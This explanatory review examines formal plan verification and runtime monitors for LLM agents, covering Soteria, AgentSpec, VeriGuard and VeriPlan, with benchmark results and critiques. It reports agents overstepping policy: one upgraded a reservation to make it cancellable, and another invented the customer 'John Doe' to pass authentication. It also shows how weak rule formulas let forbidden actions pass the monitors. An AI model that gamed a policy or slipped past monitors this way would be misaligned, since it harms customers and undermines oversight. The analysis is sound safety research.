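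Adding the monitor did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. Gemini 3 Flash completed 31 tasks both with and without it. Without the monitor, 12 of the 31 included a violation.

He and colleagues didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan. That test would show whether verifying the plan still helps once the monitor stops the violations. They also didn't repeat the breakdown for Opus or for the retail tasks, where the gains were largest.

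Most of the results come from single runs. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three planning retries to save money. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks on average, and AgentSpec, a runtime monitor without plans, on 48.0%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this test doesn't establish that Soteria succeeds more often. The difference in conformance is clearer, at 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

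With Opus, an airline task cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. A Toolathlon task, which needs only one plan, cost 43 cents with Soteria and 97 cents without it.

### What the checks leave unproved

Each of the 98 formulas begins with "for every call" of some kind, so an agent that makes no calls satisfies all of them. A plan whose only step leads to "Not permitted" would pass the policy check. It would also pass the progress check, which shows only that the plan reaches an end, because a refusal counts as an end. With Opus, Soteria's agents kept every rule and still failed 6 airline tasks, 11 retail tasks and 35 Toolathlon tasks.

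In the airline benchmark, a task succeeded if the database's final state matched the expected one. To prove success in advance, Soteria would need the expected state as a formula, so somebody would have to formalize each request as well as the policy. The sub-plans' contracts come closer to proving success than the rules do, but they guarantee only that the agent completes the request or safely denies it. They also depend on the planner interpreting the request correctly. If a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123 and the planner writes RES132, the plan passes every check as long as RES132 is also eligible for cancellation.

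He and colleagues scored conformance with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works correctly should score 100% by construction. The perfect score is evidence that the monitor works correctly, but it can't show whether a rule is missing or too weak.

Some of the published formulas are weaker than the policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger in compensation for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either rate, and another requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that gives three passengers $300 for a delay therefore satisfies both formulas, although the policy allows $150. A database rule requires every DELETE command to contain the word WHERE, so that the agent doesn't erase a whole table, but the command "DELETE FROM invoices WHERE 1 = 1" satisfies the rule and still erases every row.

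One of the airline runs shows how an agent can exploit such a gap. A customer asked GPT-5.4-mini, running without guardrails, to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled both. He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it checked only for the cancellations. Soteria's monitor would have blocked this run, since the agent never checked whether the customer had flown. But if the agent had made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the 24 airline formulas would have allowed the workaround, because the rule on cancelling requires only that a lookup has shown business class.

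### Translating plans for a model checker

Soteria's planner writes formal plans from the start, but an agent could also plan in English and have a language model translate the plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on PlanBench, a set of planning problems with known answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received a plan in English, the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal. They translated the plan into a model for the checker NuSMV and the goal into the formula ◇*goal*. NuSMV then decided whether the plan was valid. Because the formula expresses the goal itself, this step checks whether the plan achieves the goal, which Soteria leaves to the benchmark. For comparison, the researchers also asked the language models directly whether the plan was valid.

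| Model | Method | No usable verdict | Accuracy of the remaining verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Asked directly | 0% | 80.37% |
| GPT-4o | Translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-5 | Asked directly | 0% | 99.59% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% |

Model checking made the verdicts less accurate for both language models. If the missing verdicts count as wrong, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking drops to about 89%. The method also took three times as long as asking GPT-5 directly. NuSMV's check is exact, but it applies only to what the language model wrote, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's formal models passed without fully reflecting the intent of the plan. The method's advantage is that a person can inspect the formal model and the formula. For problems already written in PDDL, an ordinary plan validator can determine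 whether a plan achieves its goal without any translation, so the study is most useful as a measurement of how well language models translate.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant for everyday tasks such as organizing a week or cooking for guests. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic using templates, and translates them back into English. The user checks this translation and ticks the rules that are right. The model checker PRISM then reports any of these rules that GPT-4's plan breaks. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts at the plan.

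The English version can look right when the formula is wrong, and a user who sees only the English has no way to notice. For example, one template describes a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m., but the printed formula uses the operator for "now or at some later time", so a party on Friday would satisfy it. The template for picking up the children from school at 4 p.m. on weekdays has the same fault, so a single pick-up on Friday evening would satisfy the rule for all five days.

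Users can also set how strict each rule is. If a rule is set below 100%, VeriPlan may leave it out of a check, and a plan that breaks it can then count as valid. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a counsellor who has to escort three family members to another room, one at a time. Two of the pairs must not be left alone together. After several failed plans, the counsellor relaxes a rule to 50%. But this is the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which can be solved in seven trips without breaking any rule. The model checker had shown that particular plans were wrong, but not that no valid plan exists.

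Twelve people tried VeriPlan and rated it on seven-point scales. They gave it significantly higher scores than the language model alone for the quality of its output, its usefulness and their own satisfaction, but not for ease of use. These scores reflect the participants' opinions, and the study didn't measure how many of the plans were correct.

### Guards for single actions

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies, rather than the plan, a guard that checks the agent's actions. A language model turns a safety request into a Python function that decides whether an action is allowed, and writes a contract for the function, consisting of a precondition and a postcondition. VeriGuard tests the function and then uses Nagini, a verifier for Python, to prove that it meets the contract. If the request is ambiguous, VeriGuard asks the user to clarify it or, when no user is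 available, picks the most plausible reading. The function and its contract come from the same request, so one misreading can affect both, and the proof will still succeed.

The function checks each action while the agent is working, but a language model has to extract the function's inputs from the agent's data, which may be free text. Suppose a company has a function that is proved to allow a payment only if the invoice is approved and unpaid. A manager writes "approved once the credit note arrives", and the language model passes this on as "approved". The function then allows the payment, and the proof still holds because it doesn't cover the extraction. Soteria's monitor avoids this problem by reading its inputs from the logged tool calls, but this also means it can't enforce rules about what people write.

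Miculicich and colleagues tried four responses to a forbidden action: ending the whole task, blocking the action, returning nothing to the agent, and explaining the rule so the agent can make a new plan. They measured how often attackers succeeded in misusing an agent and how often the agent still completed its original task. Two other sets of tests cover access decisions, such as whether someone in a given role may see certain hospital records.

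AgentSpec enforces rules without using plans or proofs. For each rule, a developer specifies which kind of action triggers it, what to test and what to do if the test fails. The review by Dantas and colleagues reports that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots, and that it needed only milliseconds per rule. It did less well in the Soteria experiments. With Opus on the airline tasks, AgentSpec left 7 violations, compared with 11 for the unguarded agent. A monitor that blocks every violation of a rule should leave none, so the AgentSpec versions of the rules must have missed part of the originals. He and colleagues wrote those versions themselves, so the result may reflect their translation as much as AgentSpec.

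### Does blocking actions stop agents from finishing?

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a whole task. Runtime monitors could handle agents that plan as they go, but they checked only one action or a few at a time. Methods that checked a whole plan required it to be finite and fixed in advance, and the verified systems handled only 5 to 30 actions. The search ended in May 2026, before Soteria came out.

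The review also rates how far readers should trust the evidence, using GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Seven of the nine main claims received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. The other two were rated "moderate". These ratings are generous, because the reviewers started every claim at "high", while GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at "low". Only one person did the original screening of studies. When three of the reviewers later repeated the search and screened 37 records, they agreed that the review had left out 11 relevant studies and included 3 that didn't belong.

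One claim rated "very low" is that blocking unsafe actions makes agents less likely to complete tasks safely. It rests on a single experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used. In some runs, a second copy of the same model checked each action against the policy and could reject it. This verifier caught up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

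Those two numbers together suggest that blocking wrecked the tasks. The results without a verifier show otherwise.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed without violations, no verifier | Completed without violations, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
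| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Agents with no verifier almost never completed a task without a violation, and adding one left the rate of violation-free completion unchanged or raised it slightly. The overall completion rate also hardly changed. The verifier clearly increased computation, with agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

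Agents also completed more tasks after being blocked than after an ordinary tool error. In the runs with verifiers, they completed 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7% after a rejection, 13.1% after a tool error and 7.7% after both. Harder tasks probably cause more rejections and more errors, so these differences overstate the effect of each.

The main problem was that agents invented identifiers. In one retail task without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so GPT-OSS-20B looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. Such inventions made up over 93% of the model's violations in retail. With the verifier on, nearly every retail task that this model completed still contained a violation. An agent could force an action through after three rejections, but this happened in only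 28 episodes across the whole study. The verifier must therefore have missed most of the violations, and it is hard to see how the 94% can include them.

Soteria's results are better evidence of how blocking affects task completion, because its monitor follows formal rules. Adding the monitor left completion unchanged for one model and raised it for the other. Soteria also provides part of what Dantas and colleagues found missing, because its policy check covers a whole plan, including steps that must come later. The check guarantees that a plan follows the rules, but not that it completes the task, and the plans are small and have no loops.

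It is less clear that Soteria would have stopped John Doe. Its retail authentication formulas require an earlier lookup by email address or by name and zip code, but they don't require the details to come from the customer, so an invented name that the system accepts would satisfy them. Sah and colleagues also counted an irreversible change as a violation if the agent hadn't first summarized it and obtained the customer's explicit consent. None of Soteria's airline or retail formulas covers this, because customers give consent in the conversation and the formulas refer only to tool calls. Independently auditing Soteria's logs and conversations in this way would show how many of its conforming runs also comply with the policy as written.
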